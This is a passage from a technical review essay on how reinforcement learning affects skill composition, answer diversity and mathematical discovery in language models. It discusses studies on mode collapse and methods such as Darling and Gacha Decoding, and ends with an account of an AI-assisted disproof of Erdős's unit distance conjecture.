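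Cheng and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that reinforcement learning is uniquely necessary for this kind of generalisation. Supervised training on everything together reached 43% on new relations, not far behind reinforcement learning. The order of training made no real difference for new chains of familiar relations. After reinforcement learning, models that started from separate skills averaged 66% on these chains over three runs, compared with 67% for models that started from combined questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model with both skills could answer a quarter to a third of the combined questions, so the training had plenty of correct answers to build on.

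### Finding a pattern that training left out

Countdown tests invention better than the string problems do, because the model has to choose the combination itself. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three and four numbers. In one experiment, they removed every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C, such as 8/2 + 5 = 9, and every four-number pattern derived from it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use the missing patterns, starting with the three-number one.

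The base model could already write expressions of this form, but it very rarely did so for the puzzles they solve. Reinforcement learning therefore taught it when the pattern was useful. Learning this is closer to Boden's combinational creativity, in which a combination must have a point.

Some patterns remained hard. One way to make 24 from 8, 8, 3 and 3 is 8/(3 − 8/3), but a model that writes from left to right must commit to "8/" before it has written the bracket that makes it work. The smallest model was right 61% of the time when it divided one number by an expression of three, and 88% of the time when it divided one pair by another. The 7-billion-parameter model was right 80% and 91% of the time. Park and colleagues call this a lookahead bottleneck. It resembles the planning problem in next-token training, but models that learned Countdown by supervised training mastered the patterns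 in a different order, so the researchers attribute the order they saw here to reinforcement learning.

### How a new strategy takes shape

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) also controlled the training that came before reinforcement learning. They trained a small model from scratch on an invented language in which certain strings shorten to a single letter. If "ae" shortens to "c" and "bc" shortens to "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The model first learned from random sequences of steps that each shortened or lengthened a string. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the correct letter.

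The model had only 256 tokens for each answer, too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time, so it had to find shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". Before reinforcement learning, it solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts. The length limit was part of what made these problems hard, so the model had learned to compress its reasoning. This is a more modest achievement than finding answers that step-by-step work could never reach.

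Because the language has known rules, a program could check every step. The model first got better at single steps. Valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training, and they outnumbered single steps by about round 12,500. Once the model had found a shortcut, it kept using it on other problems. An experiment that stopped after a few thousand rounds would have shown only that the model got better at using old skills.

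Rejection fine-tuning also produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid. The reward depends on the final letter and the format, so a solution can contain an invalid step and still earn it. Suppose the model makes $G$ attempts at a problem and $n$ of them succeed. A certain step appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that GRPO, which they used, pushes the step up or down according to the sign of

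$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in two of the successes and three of the failures. The shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so the shortcut becomes rarer. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to imitate all four successes, including the two with the shortcut. This may also explain why rejection fine-tuning did so badly on Yuan and colleagues' string problems.

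How pretraining arranged the skills mattered, as well as which skills it included. Models learned shortcuts sooner when pretraining contained long runs of shortening steps. In a control experiment with about as many shortening steps but shorter runs, far fewer shortcuts emerged. A base model therefore seems to need some experience using its skills one after another, not just separately.

A larger model, Qwen3-4B, behaved similarly when simplifying logical circuits. Supervised training taught it to remove one part of a circuit at a time, but 160 of the circuits were too long for this method. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved any of these, even with 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it solved 57 of them within 16 attempts each. It used two new shortcuts correctly wherever they applied, although the variable names had changed. In 7 of 9 cases, it also used a closely related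 shortcut that training had never required.

But it never used a structurally different shortcut in the 11 cases where that shortcut would have worked. The shortcut simplifies "it is raining and cold, or it is raining" to "it is raining".

### Why another experiment found no new combinations

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) reached a less hopeful conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on arithmetic in which numbers wrap round after 10, as hours do on a clock, and replaced each number with an arbitrary symbol. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to do by working forwards. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number, which is easiest to do by working backwards.

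They taught some models only to work forwards, some only to work backwards, and some to do either, chosen at random. All of them then practised longer problems by reinforcement learning:

| Methods taught | Accuracy on longer problems before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The models that could already use both methods learned which one suited each problem and got better at carrying them out. The models that lacked one of the methods never learned it.

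A further experiment used chains of problems, in which the answer to one problem became an input to the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems brought large gains if supervised training had included chains of two, but none if it had included only the separate problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can extend the ability to combine skills but can't create it from scratch, and they acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results.

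The most likely explanation is the difficulty of the practice problems. Yuan and colleagues' model practised pairs, which it could already solve given enough attempts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model went straight from separate problems to chains of at least three. Suppose a model solves 10% of pairs and 0.1% of longer chains. With 16 attempts per problem, as in Yuan and colleagues' study, 81% of the groups of attempts at pairs would include a correct answer. With 8 attempts per problem, as in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' study, fewer than 1% of the groups of attempts at longer chains would include one, and the model would learn nothing from the rest.

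Yuan and colleagues also used a model with five times as many parameters, and 50,000 practice problems instead of 1,024. They sampled at a higher temperature and, unlike Krishnamurthy and colleagues, didn't penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. All of these differences also give rare successes a better chance to appear and spread. Because the experiments differ in so many ways at once, comparing them can't show how much each difference mattered.

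A third experiment supports the explanation based on difficulty. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) also used string functions, but its models had to apply four in a row. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. A supervised warm-up on combined problems raised it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then brought it to about 50%. String problems can produce either result, depending on whether the model sometimes succeeds at the start. On this reading, the two findings are compatible, and part of the disagreement is about whether a model that occasionally solves a pair already counts as able to combine skills.

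### Starting from no successes at all

A model that never succeeds at a task can still be trained on it without being shown any solutions. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They created a new programming notation and new puzzles so that no model could have seen the solutions. Qwen3-4B failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle in one family.

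A reward for programs that passed every test taught the model nothing, because none of its programs did. A reward for the share of tests passed helped at first but soon stalled, with almost no complete solutions. The researchers then gave partial credit first and switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%. Partial credit helped the model get started but was a poor final goal, much like nearness to the exit in a maze. This refutes the idea that a base model's failure in 128 attempts marks a fixed limit on what reinforcement learning can teach it, though programming is unusual in how easily partial credit can be given.

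Sun and colleagues also tested whether new skills transfer, using categories that they based on Boden's three kinds of creativity. Their models wrote programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a box:

| Kind of transfer | Example of training | Example of test |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Boxes of normal size | Smaller boxes with more frequent collisions |
| Combinational | Rotating boxes and rotating objects, separately | A rotating object in a rotating box |
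| Transformative | Common kinds of motion | Special starting conditions that make the ball repeat its path exactly |

After reinforcement learning, the models did well on the exploratory tests and fairly well on the combinational ones, but stayed near zero on the transformative ones. *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, found the same failure on transformative tests in mathematics, and weaker results on combination. Its models often scored above 69% on each of two separate skills but usually failed when a problem needed both. *OMEGA* suggests that combination works only when the skills are conceptually close, such as rotating boxes and rotating objects. Yuan and colleagues reply that *OMEGA*'s training never rewarded combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports them. It found that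 practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, but practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

The transformative tests require a different kind of solution but not a change of rules in Boden's sense, because a ball that repeats its path obeys the same physics as any other ball. They also measure transfer to problems the model wasn't rewarded for solving. The results are evidence that rewarding one kind of solution doesn't by itself produce another, but they don't show that a model couldn't learn the other kind if rewarded for it. In Manufactoria, where the reward did cover the new kind of problem, the model went from complete failure to mastery.

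### Predicting what training can reach

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, turns these conditions into a test that developers could run before they start reinforcement learning. It has two measurements. One is how often the base model produces a complete solution within a realistic number of attempts, with a check that some of the correct answers rest on sound reasoning. The other is how well it carries out each step of a known solution when someone else supplies the rest. Together they suggest what to do next:

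| Separate steps | Complete solutions | Likely effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Common enough to find | Makes existing solutions more reliable |
| Reliable | Rare or absent | Can teach the combination, but may need worked examples, easier problems or partial credit first |
| Unreliable | Rare or absent | Little, until the model has learned the missing steps |

Qu tested this on artificial tasks with three small models. Some models could perform every step reliably but gained nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining steps was enough for reinforcement learning to work. This agrees with Krishnamurthy and colleagues' result and with the explanation for Yuan and colleagues' different result.

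The test can't be applied directly to unsolved problems, because measuring the separate steps requires a known solution to divide up. Developers could still use it on similar solved problems, but an unsolved problem may require a step that nobody has thought of.

We also don't know how far these findings apply to frontier models. Most of the experiments used artificial tasks and models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models with up to 30 billion parameters on joined mathematics problems, where each problem after the first needs the answer to the one before. After training on pairs, the largest model solved 78% of triples, compared with 58% after ordinary reinforcement learning. So practice at combining still helps at that size. But a model that can solve 58% without that practice isn't learning to combine from nothing, and the experiment fits the first row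 of Qu's table better than the second.

The percentages from small models are probably a poor guide to frontier models, but models of any size should need some initial success because of how the training works. Larger models know more skills and have been trained on far more combinations of them, so they should occasionally succeed on many more problems, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to reinforce. The failures on transformative tests are the hardest to extrapolate, because a strategy that is new to a 4-billion-parameter model may already be familiar to a much larger one, which would only need to learn when to use it.

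Even a model that could only combine what it already knows would have much left to discover. For example, the 2026 result on the unit distance problem came from combining known ideas. The problem is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

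## Why do trained models give such similar answers, and can variety be rewarded?

A model that can combine ideas in many ways may still offer the same combination to everyone who asks. When a model's answers narrow to a few similar ones, researchers call it loss of diversity, or mode collapse. This matters for invention because a search gains nothing from later attempts that repeat the same idea.

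### Fifty answers to one question

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took about 26,000 questions from real conversations with GPT-4, choosing questions that have many good answers. They asked more than 70 models 100 of these questions, 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. To compare the answers, they used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Nearly identical texts have a similarity close to 1, while answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

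In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

The similarity scores make the effect look larger than it is. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two sensible answers to one question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. So they compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% exceeded 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a real effect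 remains. The paper's revised version describes the comparison with unrelated questions as only a reference for the scale.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and a sculptor, the next most common image, in 18.4%. Some answers included several images. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested, but the average similarity of a model's answers across all twelve was still about 0.8. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody knows how often people today would do the same. The researchers tried to collect human answers online, but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

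### Counting different answers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) compared models with a few people. The researchers gave 20 models 1,100 prompts, such as "Tell me a riddle", and sampled ten answers to each. Two answers counted as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new names didn't qualify. The researchers trained a small network on their own judgements to classify answers as the same or different, and it matched their judgements on 79% of new pairs.

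| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Usefulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

The usefulness score rewards high-quality answers, but repeated answers add nothing to it. The smallest Llama model's answers varied the most but were often poor, while the small Gemma model did well on both variety and quality.

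Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts. Although they all worked or studied at the same university, their answers varied more than those of most models. When asked to name a Fields Medal winner, they named seven different mathematicians. Four of five sample answers from GPT-4o were Maryam Mirzakhani.

This comparison is between one model and a group of people. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one person asked repeatedly for the best car would probably keep naming the same one. Consistency is also useful in medical or legal advice. Low variety is a fault when a model has to search for something new, or when it replaces many people who would have disagreed.

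### What happens after the base model

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models with versions that had received further training. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the further-trained versions strongly favoured 7. The base models also chose 7 most often, but their choices were much more evenly spread.

In a game of hide and seek, the model chose a hiding place each round, and an opponent that knew the model's probabilities searched the most likely place. The model's score was the percentage of rounds it won minus the percentage it lost, and a perfectly random player would average about 71. The largest base model scored 51. As it went through the Tulu 3 training recipe, its score fell to 6 after supervised training on sample answers, −30 after training on preferences between answers, and −34 after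 reinforcement learning. The smaller models showed the same pattern. Much of the drop therefore came from supervised training, which uses the next-token loss, and the final stage of reinforcement learning added little. This is only one recipe and one game, but it suggests that reward doesn't explain the whole effect.

People also judged short poems by the base model and two trained models. On each of four topics, they ranked a poem by the base model as most original and a poem by a trained model as most pleasant. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* reports that training on human or AI preferences made models less varied. None of the models matched the variety of a human population in tasks such as associating words with colours.

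Some of the apparent loss of variety may be harmless. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett find that trained models leave out irrelevant material and write longer answers that combine the content of several base-model answers. If a base model names a different museum in each of five answers, and a trained model lists all five every time, the trained model's answers are more alike but give each reader more choice. This can't explain the results for random numbers or hide and seek, where each answer contains only one choice.

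### How a small difference in reward becomes 99%

A model earns no more reward for using two equally good proofs than for using only one. Training can also make it favour one of them. If the model writes one proof nine times as often as the other, that proof has nine times as many chances to be reinforced, so its lead tends to grow. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) concluded in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising reward alone unavoidably collapses a language model's range of outputs.

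The penalty for moving away from the starting model works against this. Its usual form is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the model's answers. With $R(y)$ as the reward for answer $y$ and $\beta$ as the weight of the penalty, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

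The right-hand side is largest when $\pi(y)$ is proportional to the expression below it in the fraction. The best possible policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a base model gives three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9. The best policy then depends on $\beta$ as follows:

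| Weight of the penalty | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 52.5% | 28.5% | 19.0% |
| β = 0.1 | 73.1% | 16.1% | 10.8% |
| β = 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

At $\beta = 0.02$, the gap of 0.1 in reward multiplies the first answer's advantage by $e^5$, or about 148. If the reward comes from a reward model, a scoring error of 0.1 could eliminate two good answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, note that at 0.001, a commonly used value, the same gap multiplies the advantage by more than $10^{43}$. Better optimisation would not help, because the collapsed policy is the correct solution to the problem the developers set.

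When all three rewards are equal, the best policy keeps the base model's proportions of 50, 30 and 20%, whatever the value of $\beta$. In RLVR, a rare correct answer therefore stays rare compared with a common one. Suppose the base model writes a familiar proof 9% of the time, an unusual one 1% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. With a small penalty, the best policy raises the familiar proof to 90% and the unusual one to 10%, so the ratio between them is still nine to one. In real training, though, the model may stop producing the unusual proof before it ever earns a reward.

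The formula can also favour originality. Suppose the base model writes one answer a thousand times less often than another, but the rarer answer earns 0.1 more reward. The rarer answer becomes the more common of the two once $\beta$ falls below about 0.014. But a rare answer that is better gains this advantage only if the reward function scores it higher.

### Raters who prefer the familiar

Rewards based on human judgement may reduce variety. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), people who rate answers systematically prefer familiar, typical text to novel alternatives. If so, some of the loss of variety would come from the preference data, and a better algorithm trained on the same data would reproduce it.

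Even a slight preference of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose three answers are equally good, but raters add a bonus of $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y)$, which is larger for more typical answers. Putting this into the formula gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.02$, the exponent is 6, so base probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become 95%, 4% and 0.4%. Sampling whole answers from the base model at a temperature of one sixth would give the same result.

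The poetry contests offer some support. People's overall preferences correlated with pleasantness at 0.34 and with originality at −0.08, which suggests that a reward model trained on such preferences would do little to encourage original poems. But West and Potts ran contests on only four topics, so these figures are rough.

### The first token of a solution

RLVR, which rewards answers that a program has checked, also narrows outputs, even though the program doesn't favour typical text. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) traces part of this narrowing to the first token of a solution, which is usually a word such as "First", "Let" or "To". On school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave its most probable first token an average probability of 0.653 and its twentieth most probable 0.000013. When Kim and No made it start with the most probable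 token, it solved 87.7% of the problems, and when they made it start with the twentieth, it still solved 85.4%.

The first token affects what comes next. Solutions that began with different tokens also differed more in the rest of their content. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, so an opening token such as "To" gets as much as the step that solved the problem. The most common first token appears in most of the correct solutions, so it receives most of the credit given to first tokens. Its probability rose steadily during training.

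Kim and No's remedy, REFT, leaves the reward unchanged and only widens the range of practice attempts. It picks several first tokens at random from the model's top candidates and divides the attempts evenly among them. The model then writes the rest of each solution as usual. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised average accuracy on four harder mathematics tests from 37.6% to 43.8% with one attempt per problem, and from 55.4% to 59.7% with eight. Three of the tests are so small that the single-attempt gains on them amount to two to four problems each, but Kim and No found improvements in eight models.

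### Rewarding a group of answers

Another approach is to reward attempts as a group. In pass@k training, the model makes $k$ attempts at a problem, and the group earns a reward if at least one is correct. Suppose one method solves 60% of problems, a second solves the other 40%, and the model can't predict which method a problem needs. If each attempt is rewarded separately, the best policy is always to use the first method. With a group reward for eight attempts, that policy still succeeds on only 60% of problems. Choosing a method at random for each attempt succeeds on 99.6%, because it fails only when all eight attempts use the wrong one.

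The drawback in this example is that the accuracy of a single attempt falls from 60% to 50%. Pass@k training also rewards variety only when it raises the chance that at least one attempt is correct. If every attempt is already correct, eight copies of one proof get the same reward as eight different proofs.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Darling, a method that rewards answers directly for being different from each other. Darling samples eight answers to a prompt and uses a trained classifier to decide which ones mean the same thing. It then multiplies each answer's quality score by a diversity score, which depends on the share of the other answers that differ from it. For example, if there were only four answers, all jokes about programming, and two used the double meaning of "bug", each "bug" joke would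 differ from two of the other three and get a diversity score of 2/3. The other two jokes would score 1. If all four had a quality score of 0.9, the "bug" jokes would earn 0.6 and the others 0.9. A strange but worthless answer earns little because its quality score is low.

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real users, once with ordinary GRPO and once with Darling:

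| Model | Preferred to a reference answer (AlpacaEval) | Creative writing rating (EQ-Bench) | Different answers out of 10 (NoveltyBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| With GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| With Darling | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| With GRPO | 73.3% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| With Darling | 80.4% | 1531 | 4.26 |

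Darling increased variety and also raised quality above that of ordinary GRPO, perhaps because the model explores better when its attempts are more varied. It also improved accuracy on competition mathematics, whether the model had one attempt at each problem or many. But the NoveltyBench scores are biased in Darling's favour, because Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human judgements as the benchmark's own classifier. Other language models judged the quality of the answers, so the creative writing ratings don't show how human readers would respond.

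Darling's diversity score resembles the one used in novelty search, but it compares an answer only with the others in its group. A model could therefore get the highest diversity score for producing the same eight jokes every day, as long as the jokes differ from one another.

### Adjusting reward by probability

Other methods make no comparison between the meanings of answers. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the rewards of good but unlikely answers by exactly enough to cancel the base model's preferences. They choose a threshold for what counts as good and the most likely good answer $z$. Every other answer $y$ above the threshold then earns

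$$\bar{R}(y) = R(z) + \beta\left(\log \pi_{\text{base}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\right).$$

With a threshold of 0.9 and a $\beta$ of 0.02, the rewards in the three-answer example become 1.000, 1.010 and 1.018, and the best policy gives each answer a third of the probability. Changes of less than 2 per cent from the top reward are enough to undo the collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues report better quality and variety in language models and in models that design molecules. However, somebody has to choose the threshold, and the method counts two wordings of one idea as two answers.

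*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by its current probability. An outcome with a reward of 1 then gets 2 if the model produces it half the time, and 20 if it produces it 5% of the time. The model learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their original rewards, so the three answers get 36, 32 and 32%. This can also be a drawback, because nine mediocre outcomes worth 0.1 each would together appear almost as often as one excellent outcome worth 1.

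Pass@k training, Darling and both of these adjustments still use a single number as the reward. They change the information used to calculate it, which may include the other attempts or the probability of the answer. Their results support the sceptics' complaint that the usual reward discourages variety, but also show that developers can correct this without giving up scalar rewards.

### Asking for more than one answer

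Users can recover some variety without retraining the model. When Zhang and colleagues kept a model's earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time, three leading models roughly matched the variety of the eight human writers. Telling the models to be original helped only slightly.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings of their request for a metaphor, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and all five made the answers more varied by most measures. Under the strongest wordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas didn't rise by a statistically significant amount, so some of the added variety may be in the phrasing.

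Verbalized sampling asks the model to write several answers and state a probability for each. For example, a user might request five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, and a program then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Asking for a range of answers rather than the single most typical one encourages the model to include less common ideas. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends this method for collecting more varied data for reinforcement learning.

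In verbalized sampling, the list of answers may help more than the probabilities. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Gacha Decoding* that asking for a list of different answers often worked better than verbalized sampling and other earlier methods, once they tuned the list's length. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, also got the most varied answers by requesting all of them in one prompt. Lists work less well for stories and other long texts, because a model can fit only a few in one response, and separate lists tend to repeat one another.

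Using several models is another option. Liu and colleagues tested 18 models and found that none gave the best range of answers to every question. On prompts from real users, the best single model scored 23.8% of the maximum for variety and quality. Choosing the best model for each question in hindsight would have raised this to 33.0%, but a program trained to choose in advance reached only 26.3%.

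### Planning with dice

Gacha Decoding, which Geng and colleagues published in October 2026, has an ordinary random-number generator make the random choices instead of the model. The model first decides which choices will shape the answer, such as a story's setting, main character and narrator. For each choice in turn, it lists several distinct options, and the generator picks one. Later lists take account of earlier picks, so a story set in ancient Rome might lead to options involving gladiators or a senate conspiracy. The model then proposes several complete plans, the generator picks one, and the model writes the answer. Six choices with five options each give 15,625 possible sequences of picks before the final plan is chosen.

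Geng and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which is about 10 when a set of answers is as varied as ten completely different ones. They excluded any answer whose quality was below 95% of the average for ordinary sampling. On open-ended chat questions, Gacha Decoding made 256 answers from Claude Opus 4.8 about seven times as varied as ordinary sampling did. With about 55 answers, it matched the variety of 256 answers from list prompting.

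They then removed parts of the method, again using Opus 4.8 but with 128 answers to each prompt:

| Version | Chat | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| The model picks from its own lists | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| The model makes each choice without a list | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| The model lists complete plans at once | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| Each choice ignores the earlier ones | 8.0 | 8.4 |

The outside randomness matters because the model tends to choose options near the middle when it picks from its own lists. Raising the temperature is a poor substitute, since it randomises spelling and grammar along with ideas. On GPT-OSS-120B, extreme temperatures increased the chat score from 2.4 to at most 3.5, while Gacha Decoding reached 10.1. The same settings ruined most of the model's stories.

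Gacha Decoding worked even when the model always wrote its most likely next token, so that all the randomness came from outside the model. Unlike seed-conditioning, it needs no special training. It also worked better with models that followed instructions better, whereas ordinary samples often became less varied as models improved.

In a test closer to scientific work, GPT-5.5 described proteins that might bind to each of eight biological targets, and another model turned the descriptions into structures. Among the designs that passed a computational binding test, Gacha Decoding's had the most varied shapes. For one target involved in cancer treatment, it produced designs that mixed spiral and sheet-like parts, while list prompting and verbalized sampling produced only spirals. Geng and colleagues relied on predicted structures, so nobody yet knows which of these proteins would work in a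 laboratory.

The main drawback is the extra computation. With six choices, the basic procedure needs nine requests to the model for one answer, but Geng and colleagues compared the methods by the number of answers, not by the computation each answer took. Other language models judged the quality of the chat answers and stories.

The gains nevertheless show that part of the variety was never lost, because the model's parameters are the same with and without the dice. Ordinary sampling had made the model look less inventive than it was. Some losses go deeper, and dice can't recover an idea that the model never lists as an option. Yang found that a model trained with prolonged reinforcement learning usually failed on problems it had lost the ability to solve, even when given the start of a correct solution.

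## What do the mathematical discoveries of 2026 show?

Most experiments on invention in language models use puzzles and exam problems with known answers. In 2026, models began to answer mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades. The models can't have read the solutions, although they may have read the ideas used in them. The first famous case came in May, when OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. This case is also the easiest to examine, because the proof is short and nine mathematicians published their opinions of it.

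### Erdős's grid

Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives $n-1$ pairs. A square grid gives about $2n$, because each point inside it has four neighbours one unit away, and each pair uses two points.

Erdős got more pairs out of the grid by choosing a longer distance that occurs more often, then shrinking the grid until that distance became one unit. For example, each inner point has eight partners at a distance of √5, which one reaches by going one step in one direction and two steps in the other. Some longer distances do better still:

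| Squared distance | Prime factors | Partners of each inner point | Pairs, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 4 | 2n |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 4n |
| 65 | 5 × 13 | 16 | 8n |
| 1,105 | 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 | 16n |
| 32,045 | 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 | 64 | 32n |

Each extra prime doubles the number of partners, but the grid has to grow to fit the longer distance. The number of points rises roughly in proportion to the squared distance, so successive doublings multiply it by about 13, 17 and 29. Because this multiplier keeps rising, the number of partners grows more slowly than any fixed power of $n$. The total number of pairs is about $n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$ for some constant $C$, and the exponent falls towards 1 as $n$ grows.

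Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. Nobody had proved this. The best known upper bound, from 1984, is a constant times $n^{4/3}$.

### From a fixed field to a growing one

The doubling is easy to explain if we write the point $a$ steps across and $b$ steps up as the number $a + bi$, where $i^2 = -1$. Among these numbers, called Gaussian integers, 5 is not prime, because $5 = (2+i)(2-i)$. The primes 13, 17 and 29 also split into two factors. Choosing one factor from each pair and multiplying them gives a point at the required distance from the centre. Each prime doubles the number of choices, so three primes give $2^3 = 8$. Quarter turns of the grid produce four points from each choice, which makes 32 partners.

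The Gaussian integers belong to a number field, a system of numbers made by adding solutions of equations to the fractions. A field's degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its numbers. The number $a + bi$ needs two, $a$ and $b$. Other fields have higher degrees, and a mathematician could try to build a better grid from one of them.

*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, explains why trying a sequence of fields with ever higher degrees looked unpromising. Will Sawin, one of the nine authors, shows that fixing any suitable field and using more and more primes gives Erdős's bound again, with no visible improvement when the field has a higher degree.

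OpenAI's model did the reverse, fixing the primes and letting the degree grow. Among the Gaussian integers, the prime 101 has one pair of factors, but in a suitable field of degree $2f$ it has $f$ pairs. Raising the degree therefore adds choices without adding larger primes, so doubling each point's partners no longer requires multiplying the number of points by an ever larger factor. Suppose each doubling multiplies the number of points by 1,000. Since $1000^{0.1}$ is about 2, each of $n$ points then has about $n^{0.1}$ partners, and the total number of pairs is about $n^{1.1}$. This contradicts the conjecture, which rules out any fixed exponent above 1.

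Two difficulties remain. First, numbers in a field of high degree form a regular lattice in a space of many dimensions, not in a plane. The proof projects the lattice points in a bounded region onto a plane, using a kind of field in which the useful steps still have a length of exactly one after projection. Second, some choices of factors don't correspond to any number in the field, and this loss can get worse as the degree rises. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in 1964 how to find infinite sequences of fields in which such losses stay limited.

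The improvement is small. An explicit example by Alon and colleagues has an exponent of about $1 + 6 \times 10^{-38}$, and OpenAI reports that a refinement by Sawin reaches 1.014. Even with that exponent, the number of pairs per point grows only fivefold when the number of points grows by a factor of $10^{50}$. But any fixed exponent above 1 refutes the conjecture.

### How many hints would an expert need?

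Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and another of the nine, suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take $k$ bits to write down and the expert then needs time $t$, the difficulty is roughly

$$2^k + t.$$

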